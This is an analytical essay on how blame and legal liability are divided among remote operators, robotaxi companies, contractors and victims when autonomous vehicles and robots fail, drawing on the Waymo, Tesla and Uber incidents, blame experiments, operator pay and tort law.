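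The resemblance to the headlines after Three Mile Island is obvious, and it fits Elish's prediction that people will blame the operator before anyone has investigated. But Reuters, in its headline for a story about the same page, held "Waymo robotaxis" responsible. Two headlines can't establish what the press as a whole thought, but they do show how easily a sequence of events becomes an explanation. Shepardson writes that the other cars passing the bus "prompted" the Waymo car to ask its question, a connection the board never made.

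The "human error" explanation is likely to spread, partly because the assistant's part is easy to report. It consists of a question, a one-word reply and the name of a town. The other possible causes involve an unreleased camera image, a threshold somewhere in the software and a management decision from the previous autumn. A journalist with an hour to write the story can check the reply and quote it.

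The board's final report may give a fuller account, but as of early December 2026 the board does not appear to have published a probable cause. The investigation opened in January 2026, and Koopman expects such reports to take 12 to 24 months. He also points out that the board usually addresses recommendations for the same incident to several parties, such as a manufacturer, a fleet operator and a regulator.

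There also seems to be no public account of whether Waymo retrained the assistant, dismissed them or did nothing. The board did not name the assistant, and in the statement quoted by School Bus Fleet, Waymo only thanked the board and promised to cooperate. Newspapers, by contrast, published Rafaela Vasquez's name and criminal record. As far as anyone outside Waymo can tell, being publicly blamed in Austin did the assistant little harm.

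The evidence that blaming the assistant protected the technology is also weak. "Human error" could have made the software look better, but a robotaxi company that blames its assistant also has to admit that its car needed one. Senator Edward J. Markey's office treated the assistant's wrong answer as proof that remote workers hold "significant power" over cars that companies sell as autonomous.

### Whether the software can refuse bad advice

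The seven companies all assured Senator Markey that their software would ignore dangerous guidance, but their assurances varied in strength. Waymo told him that its system "can also reject" an assistant's suggestions if it determines this is appropriate. Zoox made the stronger claim that its robotaxi "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

The Austin incident shows that software's ability to reject a remote operator's advice is not a dependable safeguard. The car had stopped for the bus, and its software was uncertain enough about the bus's signals to request help. After receiving the operator's answer, the car drove past the flashing lights and two extended stop arms at close range without stopping, although its own sensors were working. This is consistent with Waymo's statement, because software that can reject advice may still fail to do so.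 It would have violated Zoox's promise, had that promise applied to this car, because the answer plainly conflicted with reality.

Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the assistant outdated information. This is unlikely. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres, and the car was standing still in front of a bus whose stop arms stayed out throughout. A picture would have had to be many seconds old to mislead anyone about that, and nothing public suggests that it was. (The office also asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence, which is unknown.)

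A better explanation may be that the software can check some kinds of advice and not others. If an assistant suggests a path through a parked van, the software can reject it because the car's sensors can detect the van. If an assistant wrongly says that a school bus's signals are off, the sensors may find no obstacle because the lane beside the bus may be clear. Waymo similarly said in its recall report that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a stopped bus. That gives some protection to a child who steps out, but cars are meant to stop for school buses so that a child's safety doesn't depend on it. If this explanation is right, the software's power to refuse advice protects best against collisions and least against a misunderstanding of what the car is looking at, which is the kind of thing it asks assistants about.

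The companies ask the public to trust this safeguard, but they have not published how often assistants give wrong answers, how often the software rejects those answers, or even how often assistants intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether mistakes like the one in Austin happen once in a hundred answers or once in ten million. A high number of requests for help would not by itself mean that a car is unsafe, because a car programmed to be cautious may make more of them.

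### Santa Monica, where nobody asked

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road in front of the Waymo car, which braked from 17 mph. Waymo says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her, and she had minor injuries.

A remote assistant in Novi was also involved here, but only after the collision. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the assistant called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

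The assistant could not have done more. Braking at 0.92 g, the rate police measured for Uber's Volvo in Tempe, a car slows from 17 to 6 mph in just over half a second. The camera picture would have taken 0.15 seconds to reach Michigan, and a command about as long to come back. That leaves roughly a quarter of a second to notice the girl and react, which nobody could do reliably, even if Waymo had assigned someone to watch this one car.

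There is no remote worker to blame in the more serious of the two incidents, so any argument about fault has to concern the car's speed outside a school, its software, the girl, and the adults who let her out there. A remote assistant's risk of being blamed depends heavily on whether the software sent a question first. Programming cars to send remote assistants more questions may make the cars safer, but it also means that the records of more failures will include a person's answer.

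### Remote drivers at Tesla

A remote assistant who answers a question can always point out that the software chose what to do next, but a remote driver can't. Tesla lets its remote operators drive at up to 10 mph. By November 2026 they had crashed five robotaxis, out of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes reported since July 2025, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a financial newsletter's analysis of the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

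Details of three of them are available.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Remote operator marked in the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A kerb and a metal fence | 8 mph | No |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph | No |
| May 2026, Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph | Yes |

In both Austin crashes, an employee in the car had asked for help because the software could not proceed or needed guidance. Electrek reported that the fence crash caused an injury that did not need hospital treatment.

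These operators had more control than the assistant in Michigan, so they seem to deserve more of the blame. How much more depends on what they could see and how quickly the car responded. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in that time, enough to turn a near miss into a scraped wing. Tesla did not tell the senator what its delays are. It called the stump in Houston "hidden", which, if true, partly excuses the operator. Hitting the barricade is harder to excuse, unless the cameras showed it badly.

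Tesla also chose to let people drive this way. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) contrasts this with Waymo's slower and, as of February, unused recovery tool. The article notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, which is to be expected because crash reports leave out interventions that avoid one. Operators also take over mainly when the software is already stuck, so they face difficult spots such as dead ends and building sites. Without knowing how many interventions succeeded, we cannot conclude from five crashes that the operators drive badly.

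Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, which is good evidence that their staff seldom or never drive the cars. Their remote assistants could still have contributed to a crash without being listed as the driver, because a car that hits something after an assistant's wrong answer is still driving itself. The Austin school bus incident wouldn't appear in these data because it involved no crash.

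### How the operator disappears from the data

Tesla's reports understated the human's part in an accident, whereas Elish's theory would lead us to expect them to exaggerate it. A copy of the regulator's record of the barricade crash, Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), lists the type of driver or operator as "None" and the automated driving system as "Verified Engaged". Someone who read only those entries would conclude that the software had hit the barricade by itself. But according to the written narrative, a teleoperator "took over vehicle control" and then drove into it.

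The public could not read that narrative until May 2026. Tesla was the only robotaxi company that withheld all of its crash narratives as confidential business information, arguing that publication would harm it financially. As a result, the published record attributed a person's mistake to the machine for months.

Part of the confusion comes from the form. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines an automated system as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before a crash until the crash ended. Tesla could therefore correctly report the system as engaged even though a person had taken control 20 seconds before the crash. "None" is harder to defend, because it means no individual was responsible for any part of the driving.

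The Houston report lists a remote operator, but this doesn't establish that somebody elsewhere was driving, which is what Electrek takes Tesla to be telling the government. NHTSA uses the single category "Remote" for anyone outside the vehicle who can drive it, act as a fallback or only assist. According to the narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the software was being "supported remotely" when the car went onto a grassy slope, and a "remote assistance operator" was recovering the car when it hit the stump. The operator was probably driving by then, but Tesla's wording leaves room for doubt about who steered onto the grass.

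The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026), a research body funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to separate remote driving from remote assistance on the form and to record what was controlling the vehicle immediately before impact. Both changes would be cheap, and with them, readers could have seen that a human was driving in the barricade crash without reading the narrative. The form would still not record what a remote assistant saw before giving a wrong answer, which is the evidence missing in Austin.

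Almost all of the public record concerns cars. The federal reporting order applies to vehicles with driving automation, and there seems to be no comparable public register for pavement delivery robots or humanoid robots. Remote workers also help run some of these robots. If a worker guides one into a pedestrian, the first account of who was in control will probably come from the worker's employer.

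## Whom people blame in experiments

In a hypothetical crash, a car has two drivers, one a person and the other software. One steers, while the other watches and steps in if the first makes a mistake. A pedestrian appears, the first driver fails to swerve, the second doesn't step in, and the pedestrian dies. Which driver deserves more blame, the person or the software?

Awad and Levine (2020) asked Americans in five studies whom they blamed for a crash. The story resembles the Tempe crash but leaves out details that made Rafaela Vasquez look bad, such as the phone. Unlike in real accidents, the human and the machine make the same mistake and swap roles between versions, so a difference in blame cannot come from what they did.

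### When the driver and the car both fail

Participants rated how much each driver was to blame on a 100-point scale. In the first three studies, they also answered how much each driver had caused the death, and the researchers combined the answers. In most of the studies, some participants rated the car and others rated the company behind it.

| Study | Participants in the comparison | What they read | Extra blame for the human (points out of 100) |
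|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | A short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | A short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | A choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | A realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people matched to the US population | The same kind of news article | 2.6 |

The human received more blame in every study, but the gap was smallest in the best sample. The fourth and fifth studies had the same design and differed mainly in who took part, which suggests that the online workers exaggerated the effect. In the national sample, the machine's blame score was in the mid-60s and the human's was 2.6 points higher. The difference is statistically reliable, and 33 of 40 demographic subgroups also blamed the human more. Awad and Levine conclude that juries would probably be biased towards absolving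 manufacturers when both drivers err, and that federal rules may be a better way to set safety standards, but such a small gap is weak evidence for these conclusions.

The machine's score matters more for the moral crumple zone argument. In the first study, software that failed as the main driver scored 68 when its backup was also software, but 57 when its backup was a person. In the second, a fully automated car scored 76 and a car with a human supervisor scored 59.5. These results are probably the best evidence for Elish's claim that a human operator draws blame away from the technology. Participants rated each driver separately and could have given both 100, so blaming the person more did not require them to blame the machine less. However, people who read about two failing machines may have held one manufacturer responsible for both, which could also explain the difference. The researchers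 also made these comparisons only with online workers.

Awad and Levine also tested crashes in which the main driver was correctly avoiding the pedestrian until the second driver took over and swerved into the pedestrian. Participants gave the driver who made the mistake about 60 points more blame than the other, and whether that driver was human made no reliable difference.

This second story is closer to remote assistance. In Austin, the Waymo car had correctly stopped for the school bus before the assistant's answer sent it on. Readers who think only the assistant made a mistake would probably put most of the blame there, while those who think the software should also have detected the stop arms would divide the blame more evenly. If so, how a news report describes the software's part could affect blame far more than any general bias against humans.

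### When the car drives alone

In other experiments, people judged machines more harshly than they judged humans. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two such studies. In the first, 198 participants each read six stories in which a driver's mistake caused a crash. The driver was a person for half the groups and an automated vehicle for the others. The automated vehicle received more blame for the same mistake. It also received more blame overall in the second study, which had 317 participants and five stories, but the result was inconclusive for simple driving situations.

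Participants also assigned less blame for mistakes made in difficult conditions. In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants thought the automated vehicles were more likely than the human drivers to make a mistake in these situations, but still blamed the vehicles more. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but their data do not establish this.

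These results are compatible with Awad and Levine's, and Awad worked on both studies. Franklin and colleagues' participants judged a single driver, with nobody else to blame, while Awad and Levine's judged a person and a machine in the same crash. People may well hold a machine to a strict standard when it drives alone, but relax that standard when a human was supposed to be watching. If so, a robotaxi company could benefit from mentioning its remote assistant after a crash.

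Several other studies suggest that people blame the machine or its maker. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an automated vehicle than for one caused by a human driver (reviewed in Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026, *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*). In an experiment by Furlough and colleagues, participants blamed a robot almost as much as a human when they read that it was autonomous, but about as much as the surroundings when they read that it was not (described in Stedtler and Leventi, 2025, *Who is responsible?*).

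Ordinary people also seem willing to assign blame despite the responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves blame for what a learning machine does. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024) reports an experiment in the United States, Japan and Germany in which participants held artificial agents morally responsible, and blamed a team of a human and a robot about as much as a team of two humans. The experiment does not show whether this blame is justified.

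Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) found that people still assigned some blame to the occupants of fully automated cars, who had no controls. Their paper *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the 2020 paper, suggests that people may see a passenger as accepting some responsibility just by getting in.

### When the driver could hardly react

Neither driver in Awad and Levine's stories has an excuse, but the human driver does in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022). The study's 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met an unknown situation and demanded that the driver take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed. Fifty people read each of five versions, in which the driver had been paying full attention,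 had looked at the entertainment screen for a short or long time, or had daydreamed for a short or long time.

Participants understood what distraction does to a driver. They rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation, and thought that less aware drivers were less able to avoid the crash. But this did not lead them to blame the driver any less. In the researchers' statistical model, the driver received about 65 points more responsibility than the vehicle and 56 points more than the manufacturer. Distracted drivers received roughly 10 points more than attentive ones, and daydreamers about as much as people who had chosen to use the screen. (The paper's description of the long daydream says it lasted "a few seconds", so the comparison between short and long distractions is weak.)

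Some of this blame is reasonable. A driver who chose to read the news can't use the resulting slow reaction as an excuse. This justification is weaker for a driver whose mind wandered, and barely applies to one who was watching the road and had no time to respond. Yet Beckers and colleagues found no sign that blame shifted to the car or its maker in those versions. This is stronger evidence for Elish's argument than Awad and Levine's results, because participants blamed the driver while recognising that the driver had limited control.

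The main weakness is that the researchers deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, which included legal, causal and moral responsibility as well as the duties of a role. Someone who thought only that the driver had a duty to take over, or would be legally liable, could give a high score without believing that the driver deserved blame. Participants who mentioned the manufacturer's shortcomings in written comments tended to give it more responsibility and the driver less. This suggests that paying attention to the design affects how people assign responsibility, but these participants may have written their comments to justify a view they already held.

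Professionals can hold each other just as responsible. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed. The survey specified that the crew would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Even so, 21 of the 34 chose the crew when the ambulance was not on an emergency run, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency runs, the numbers were 19, nine and six. Those who chose the crew both times gave it about 85 percent of the responsibility.

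The survey covered one small fire station, which can't represent a profession, and it asked about operational responsibility, not legal liability. Respondents might also have assumed that the crew had medical or supervisory duties. Still, the respondents could end up in that ambulance, and most of them assigned the responsibility to themselves. One disagreed and would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash during it.

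### Mock jurors

When people in an experiment rate a company's blame out of 100, the company pays nothing. A jury in a civil case may have to divide fault into percentages that decide who pays, which forces it to choose between the parties. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault this way for harms involving generative AI, such as a scam using a cloned voice or the deletion of a business's data.

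Participants first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI. About 36 percent of the participants included in this analysis gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again without it.

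One participant first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the same participant assigned 25 percent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user. The AI's 15 points and 10 of the company's had shifted to the victim and the user.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. That figure overstates the pattern, because the victim's and user's percentages rise even if a participant simply scales up the remaining shares. Under the stricter test, which allows for this scaling, the victim or user gained at the company's expense in 26 of 95 answers. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and compare it to Elish's moral crumple zone. The tendency is worth worrying about, but most participants who blamed the AI did not shift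 blame from the company in this way.

Applying this to robots takes some guesswork. The users in these stories were customers, not employees whom the deploying company had trained and supervised, and jurors may treat the two differently. Nguyen and colleagues also cite older research by Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. This makes Awad and Levine's prediction about juries less certain. No published mock-jury experiment appears to have tested the prediction directly with a safety driver or a remote operator.

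### How responsible overseers feel

These participants all judged somebody else, whereas Faas and colleagues asked the 274 overseers of their simulated drone about their own responsibility. In each critical situation, a decision aid left participants with one, two, four or six possible actions, and they had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

After the unavoidable crash in the last round, participants rated their own moral responsibility, the AI's and the developer's on seven-point scales. Participants left with one action felt less responsible than the others, but ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI did not differ significantly either, but the results show a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

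Participants with only one action could still reject it, but they did so in 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it could not save the drone, so they barely had a choice. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices" to keep a human formally responsible.

The experiment gives more reason for concern than this warning suggests. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so participants with six options had no more real control over it than those with one. Yet participants with several options felt more responsible, in line with the control they seemed to have. Two options were enough to produce this effect, and a remote assistant answering a yes-or-no question like the one in Austin has two. The assistant could therefore feel responsible for an outcome that neither answer would have changed.

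Faas and colleagues measured self-blame, which could differ greatly from the blame a newspaper reader or juror would assign. Overseers in this experiment felt less responsible when the system visibly took away their choices, whereas Beckers and colleagues' readers did not blame drivers less for being less able to act. The comparison is loose, since losing options is different from losing attention. A better test would show recordings of the drone task to a second group and ask how much they blamed the overseer and the overseer's employer. Faas and colleagues did not ask about the employer, so we can't tell whether participants who felt less responsible thought the organisation should take more of the blame.

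### Guilt without a broken rule

Online volunteers lose nothing when an imaginary drone crashes. The closest evidence on operators whose decisions have real victims comes from military drone crews and concerns moral injury, which can occur even if nobody else blames the operator. *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* describes it as harm caused by an operator's own judgment that they have betrayed a deep belief about how a good person should behave.

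In an interview with Radboud University, Tine Molendijk, who studies moral injury in soldiers, says distance does not protect remote operators from guilt. In a typical firefight in Afghanistan, soldiers saw flashes in the mountains, not the people they were killing. A drone pilot wearing video goggles can follow a person until that person seems to be standing next to the pilot, and then see the result of the attack up close.

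*Crisis Governance at the Joints*, citing Molendijk and two colleagues, reports that operators can feel "tragic remorse" even when they broke no procedure and nobody assigned them responsibility. It adds that a constant flow of information can give operators an illusion of control, then leave them feeling powerless when a sensor fails or the information conflicts. Faas and colleagues' participants experienced a similar illusion in the last round.

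It isn't known how common such guilt is. According to a presentation by the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026), most research on moral injury has been on personnel in the field, and little is understood about how moral injury relates to combat among remote aircraft crews. Unlike these crews, robotaxi assistants don't set out to harm anyone, and they may move on to another car within seconds without learning what happened. But some do see the consequences, as the assistant who called 911 after the Santa Monica collision may have. An operator who feels guilty without being at fault may accept blame they could have contested, as Elish suggested.

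### Distance, workload, authority and pay

Remote operators differ from the people in most of these stories in where they sit, how many robots they oversee, what they are allowed to do and what they earn. Researchers have tested only one of these differences, authority, and only partly. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) randomly assigned 300 participants to one of three versions of a legal decision. As the AI's involvement increased, the average rating of human responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 out of seven, and the AI's rose from 1.99 to 4.76. However, the versions changed the AI's involvement and the human's authority together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Participants may also have been largely repeating what they had read about who was in charge.

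No published experiment appears to vary a remote operator's distance from the robot while keeping the operator's controls the same. Distance could reduce blame because a worker hundreds of miles away seems less involved. It could also increase blame because participants may imagine someone sitting safely at a desk and not paying attention. An experiment could test this by changing one sentence in the story participants read.

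The effect of workload on blame also seems to be untested. An experiment could vary whether the assistant who gave a wrong answer was responsible for one car or 43, and had three seconds or thirty to respond. If people blame an overloaded assistant less, publishing staffing levels after an accident would help protect workers from unfair blame. Beckers and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that people would, since their participants recognized that the driver was less able to act but blamed the driver just as much.

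There seems to be no experiment on pay either. Readers might excuse a poorly paid contractor more readily than a well-paid employee, or they might assume that a poorly paid worker was careless. The operator's social identity could matter too. Stedtler and Leventi argue, without an experiment, that when robots make errors, people may disproportionately blame members of disadvantaged groups who do not behave as their social role demands. The abuse that Vasquez received for being transgender makes this plausible, but one case can't show whether people would have blamed a different driver less for the same crash.

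## Pay, outsourcing and who pays compensation

The operator's employer can determine who must compensate the victim of a crash, though the operator's pay has little bearing on it. Both are hard to find out. Senator Markey asked the seven companies fourteen questions about their remote operators, covering licences, drug tests and working hours, but none about wages or staff turnover. Much of what outsiders know comes from job advertisements.

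### Who employs the operators

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in two cities in the Philippines, and the rest work in Arizona and Michigan. Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey in a letter that the Philippine agents need a driving licence that their own country recognises, a clean driving record and upper-intermediate English. They learn local road rules in training but don't need an American licence. Markey's office found that none of the other six companies uses overseas operators, and it called the practice risky.

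An American licence is a poor test for this job. It shows that somebody passed an exam on one state's rules and can handle a car, but a remote assistant has to interpret camera images from whichever city the next request comes from. The agent who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus, for example, worked in Michigan. Waymo's certification tests, which agents must pass for each type of request, are probably more relevant, though Waymo hasn't published the results.

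Waymo oversees the Philippine agents through unnamed "vendor partners". Judging by job advertisements, it also uses contractors in the United States. In May 2026 TaskUs, an outsourcing company with about 60,000 employees, sought people to guide driverless cars in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. TaskUs did not name the client, but Waymo operates in all four cities and has used the advertisement's term for the job, "fleet response". TaskUs also advertised for a *Waymo Team Lead-3* to run a dispatch team that supports autonomous vehicles. It offers clients safety drivers and roadside recovery crews as well, so one contractor could employ almost everybody who might be involved when a vehicle fails.

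TaskUs's May advertisement describes a bigger job than Waymo described to the senator. Waymo wrote that its agents do not monitor vehicles and only respond to requests, but TaskUs tells applicants that they will "monitor AV behavior and intervene when necessary to prioritize safety". If the client is Waymo, the worker's written duties go well beyond what the system lets them do, and a lawyer looking for someone to blame would quote the advertisement.

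Other companies keep the work in-house. Tesla's remote operators are its own employees in Texas and California, and Aurora's can receive bonuses and shares in the company. Aurora's staff work twelve-hour day or night shifts with three or four days off a week, while shifts at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, last seven and three-quarter hours, including 80 minutes of breaks. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. These details matter for blame because whoever wrote the roster is partly responsible for a mistake made in the eleventh hour of a night shift.

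Outside the car industry, the company that employs the operators is often further removed from the one that designs the machines. The Tokyo company Telexistence makes robots that restock drinks in more than 300 Japanese convenience stores, but a separate firm, Astro Robotics, monitors them from Manila. Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines* describes how, when a robot drops a can, a worker puts on a virtual-reality headset and uses joysticks to pick it up. In Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023), Astro Robotics said that it trains and develops workers and leaves the manufacturing to others.

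Less is known about the operators of humanoid robots. *Operating a Humanoid With Your Body Is a Hot Job in China's Hardware Capital* describes workers at IO-AI Tech, a start-up near Shenzhen, who wear motion-tracking equipment to control humanoids for factories and shops. 1X, which sells a home humanoid called NEO, said in 2025 that its staff could operate the robot remotely for chores it had not learned, if the owner agreed. Neither company seems to have published what these workers earn.

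### Whether the work is low-paid

The evidence on pay for remote assistance is patchy and differs sharply by country, but press reports often treat the work as cheap labour. TechSpot, for example, compared Waymo's agents to the contract workers who helped train ChatGPT, often for as little as $15 an hour.

In Novi, Michigan, where Waymo has remote assistants, TaskUs' *Autonomous Vehicle Roadside Assistance Agent* offers $25 an hour for rescuing stranded driverless cars, with 10 percent more at night. A listing in ZipRecruiter's *21 Transdev Jobs Hiring in Michigan* offers $24 to $30 for an autonomous vehicle specialist in the same town. Neither job is remote assistance, but both draw on similar workers. May Mobility's *Remote Assistance Specialist* (2026) is closer, at $55,000 to $70,000 a year, though that person also trains and coaches the ordinary agents, who presumably earn less. (The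 TaskUs advertisement for remote guidance has a statement on pay transparency next to a salary range with no figures in it.)

Outsource Accelerator reports that Astro Robotics' workers earn about $250 to $315 a month, roughly what a call centre agent earns, and that each manages up to 50 robots. Telexistence offered operators in Japan at least 1,450 yen an hour, according to SoraNews24's *Convenience store robot pilots wanted, wages start at 1,450 yen per hour* (2022). The best-known figure for delivery robots dates from 2019, when the *San Francisco Chronicle* reported that the start-up Kiwi paid operators in Colombia less than $2 an hour to guide its robots around Berkeley, California.

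| Work | Place | Pay | Compared with local wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside help for driverless cars | Michigan | $25 an hour | Nearly twice the state minimum, and close to the US median |
| Remote assistance, with training duties | Michigan | $55,000 to $70,000 a year | Above the US median |
| Operating shop robots (2022) | Japan | From 1,450 yen an hour | About 40 percent above Tokyo's minimum |
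| Operating shop robots | Manila | $250 to $315 a month | About the legal minimum |
| Guiding delivery robots (2019) | Colombia | Under $2 an hour | Above the legal minimum |

The Michigan jobs are therefore not low-paid, at least by national standards, but the Manila robot operators are low-paid even by local standards. The minimum wage in Metro Manila was 695 pesos a day from July 2025, or about $12, which is $265 a month for a five-day week and $315 for a six-day week. A full-time operator on the Japanese rate would have earned about $1,800 a month, so moving the job to Manila cut its cost to roughly a sixth.

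There seems to be no public wage figure for Waymo's Philippine agents. CleanTechnica's *Waymo's Remote Operations Strategy Highlights Why the Philippines is a Critical Hub* (2026) reports that they include people with backgrounds in mapping, vehicle data and driver assistance systems, which would suggest better pay than a call centre offers. But that description comes from the Philippine outsourcing industry's trade association, which has an interest in presenting the work as skilled.

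Rafaela Vasquez's wage is less well documented than her working conditions. Better pay might not have kept her eyes on the road, since boredom is a problem for well-paid pilots too.

None of these workers could pay compensation for a serious injury, so a victim has to find someone else who is liable. A Manila operator on $315 a month would need more than 2,000 years to earn $8 million, and a Michigan roadside agent would need about 154 years.

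### How a claim reaches somebody who can pay

An employee who carelessly injures somebody while working is personally liable for the loss. Vicarious liability makes the employer liable as well, even if it did nothing wrong. In theory the employer can recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice*, a British case from 1957, a lorry driver who had reversed into his own father had to reimburse the company for the damages. Employers very rarely try this, and California requires them to cover losses that employees incur by doing their jobs.

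An employer can avoid liability if the employee had abandoned the job for personal business, but usually not just because the employee did the job badly. If a remote assistant is texting a friend when a request arrives and answers it without looking, the answer is still part of the work.

Hiring a contractor changes the position. The contractor is vicariously liable for its own employees, but the company that hired the contractor generally is not. There are important exceptions:

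- The company kept control over how the contractor's workers did the job.
- It was careless in choosing the contractor.
- It owed the public a duty that the law does not let it hand to anybody else.

Waymo could have trouble with more than one of these. To reassure Senator Markey, it wrote that its vendors work under "direct Waymo supervision", that agents can use only the tools Waymo has certified them for, and that it decertifies them at once for mistakes. A victim's lawyer could cite these statements as evidence that Waymo controls the work. Waymo also carries passengers under state permits. In *Eli v. Murphy* (1952), the California Supreme Court held a licensed freight carrier liable for an independent contractor's careless driving, partly so that carriers could not avoid their duties to the public by contracting them out. No court appears to have applied this reasoning to remote assistance,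 but it fits a robotaxi company rather well.

A victim can also claim against the designer directly. Product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defective design or an inadequate warning, and a company that puts one person in charge of too many robots may itself be negligent. These claims do not depend on what the operator did, but they are expensive to prove because the victim needs the company's internal documents and experts who can explain what the software should have done.

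Under comparative fault, a jury divides responsibility by percentage among the parties at fault, who may include the victim. If Elaine Herzberg's family had gone to trial in Arizona and the jury had put 30 percent of the fault on her for crossing where she did, a $10 million award would have fallen to $7 million.

The percentages matter most when a defendant has no money. Under several liability, which Arizona and Florida mostly follow, each party pays only its own share, so the victim can't collect that defendant's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any liable defendant, who must then try to recover the others' shares. Some states mix the two. California, for example, holds defendants jointly liable for medical bills and lost earnings but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

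Companies can also move the cost between themselves with an indemnity clause, a contract term in which one company promises to reimburse another for certain claims. An outsourcing firm might promise to cover claims that result from its workers' mistakes, or a robot company might promise to cover the outsourcing firm to get a lower price. The victim isn't bound by the clause and can still sue whoever is liable. The contracts between robotaxi companies and their vendors are private, so outsiders can't tell which company would ultimately pay if an operator in Manila gave a wrong answer.

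### Uber's settlement

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum. Federal investigators had barely started work, and prosecutors did not charge Vasquez until more than two years later.

The speed of the settlement makes sense given who could have been liable. Uber designed the software, operated the car and employed the driver. It might have argued that Vasquez had abandoned her job by streaming a programme, but this would probably have failed because she was in its car, on its route, during her shift. So Uber stood to pay for her mistakes and its own, and it could have reduced the bill only by blaming Herzberg, Arizona or the city of Tempe. A trial would also have exposed its engineers to questioning under oath.

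When the company employs the operator, the victim's lawyer may have the strongest interest in blaming the operator. The same company pays whether the fault lies with the design or the employee, and one video is enough to prove that an employee was looking at her lap, while proving a design defect could take years. Elish's account of the moral crumple zone leaves out this reason for blaming the operator, which has nothing to do with protecting the technology.

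### Ten million dollars, divided four ways

Suppose a delivery robot badly injures a pedestrian. A jury sets the damages at $10 million and puts 80 percent of the fault on the remote operator and 20 percent on the company that designed the robot. The assumptions in the table are that liability is several, the victim was not at fault and there is no indemnity clause. Employers are liable for their employees' share of the damages, but the designer is not liable for a contractor's share. The private owner was supervising their own robot and has $100,000 of insurance and no other money.

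| Who the operator is | Who pays the operator's $8 million | Designer pays | Victim receives | Designer would pay if the jury reversed the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The designer's employee | The designer | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Employee of a well-insured contractor | The contractor | $2 million | $10 million | $8 million |
| Employee of a contractor that can pay only $3 million | The contractor, in part | $2 million | $5 million | $8 million |
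| A private owner | The owner's insurer, in small part | $2 million | $2.1 million | $8 million |

A designer that employs the remote operator pays for both its own share of the fault and the operator's, so it owes the full damages however the jury divides the blame. A designer that does not employ the operator pays only its own share. If damages are $10 million, moving ten percentage points of blame from the design to the operator saves this designer $1 million but saves an employing designer nothing.

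Blaming an operator therefore protects a system's makers from compensation claims only when someone else, or nobody, is liable for the operator's actions. The victim loses most when the operator is a private owner. Reversing the percentages of fault would have raised the same pedestrian's compensation from $2.1 million to $8.1 million.

Joint and several liability would remove most of the designer's advantage when the other party is short of money. The designer would end up paying $7 million if the other party were the financially weak contractor, and $9.9 million if it were the private owner. The $9.9 million would stay the same if the jury reversed the percentages, because only $100,000 can be recovered from the owner. The designer would still end up paying only $2 million if the other party were the well-insured contractor.

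An indemnity clause can undo the result. If the designer had promised to cover the contractor's losses, it would bear the full $10 million, just as if the operator were its own employee. If the contractor had promised to cover the designer's losses, the designer would bear nothing, provided the contractor could pay. A designer that wants to save money by outsourcing its operators therefore needs a solvent contractor that has agreed to unfavourable terms, and such a contractor would presumably charge for the risk.

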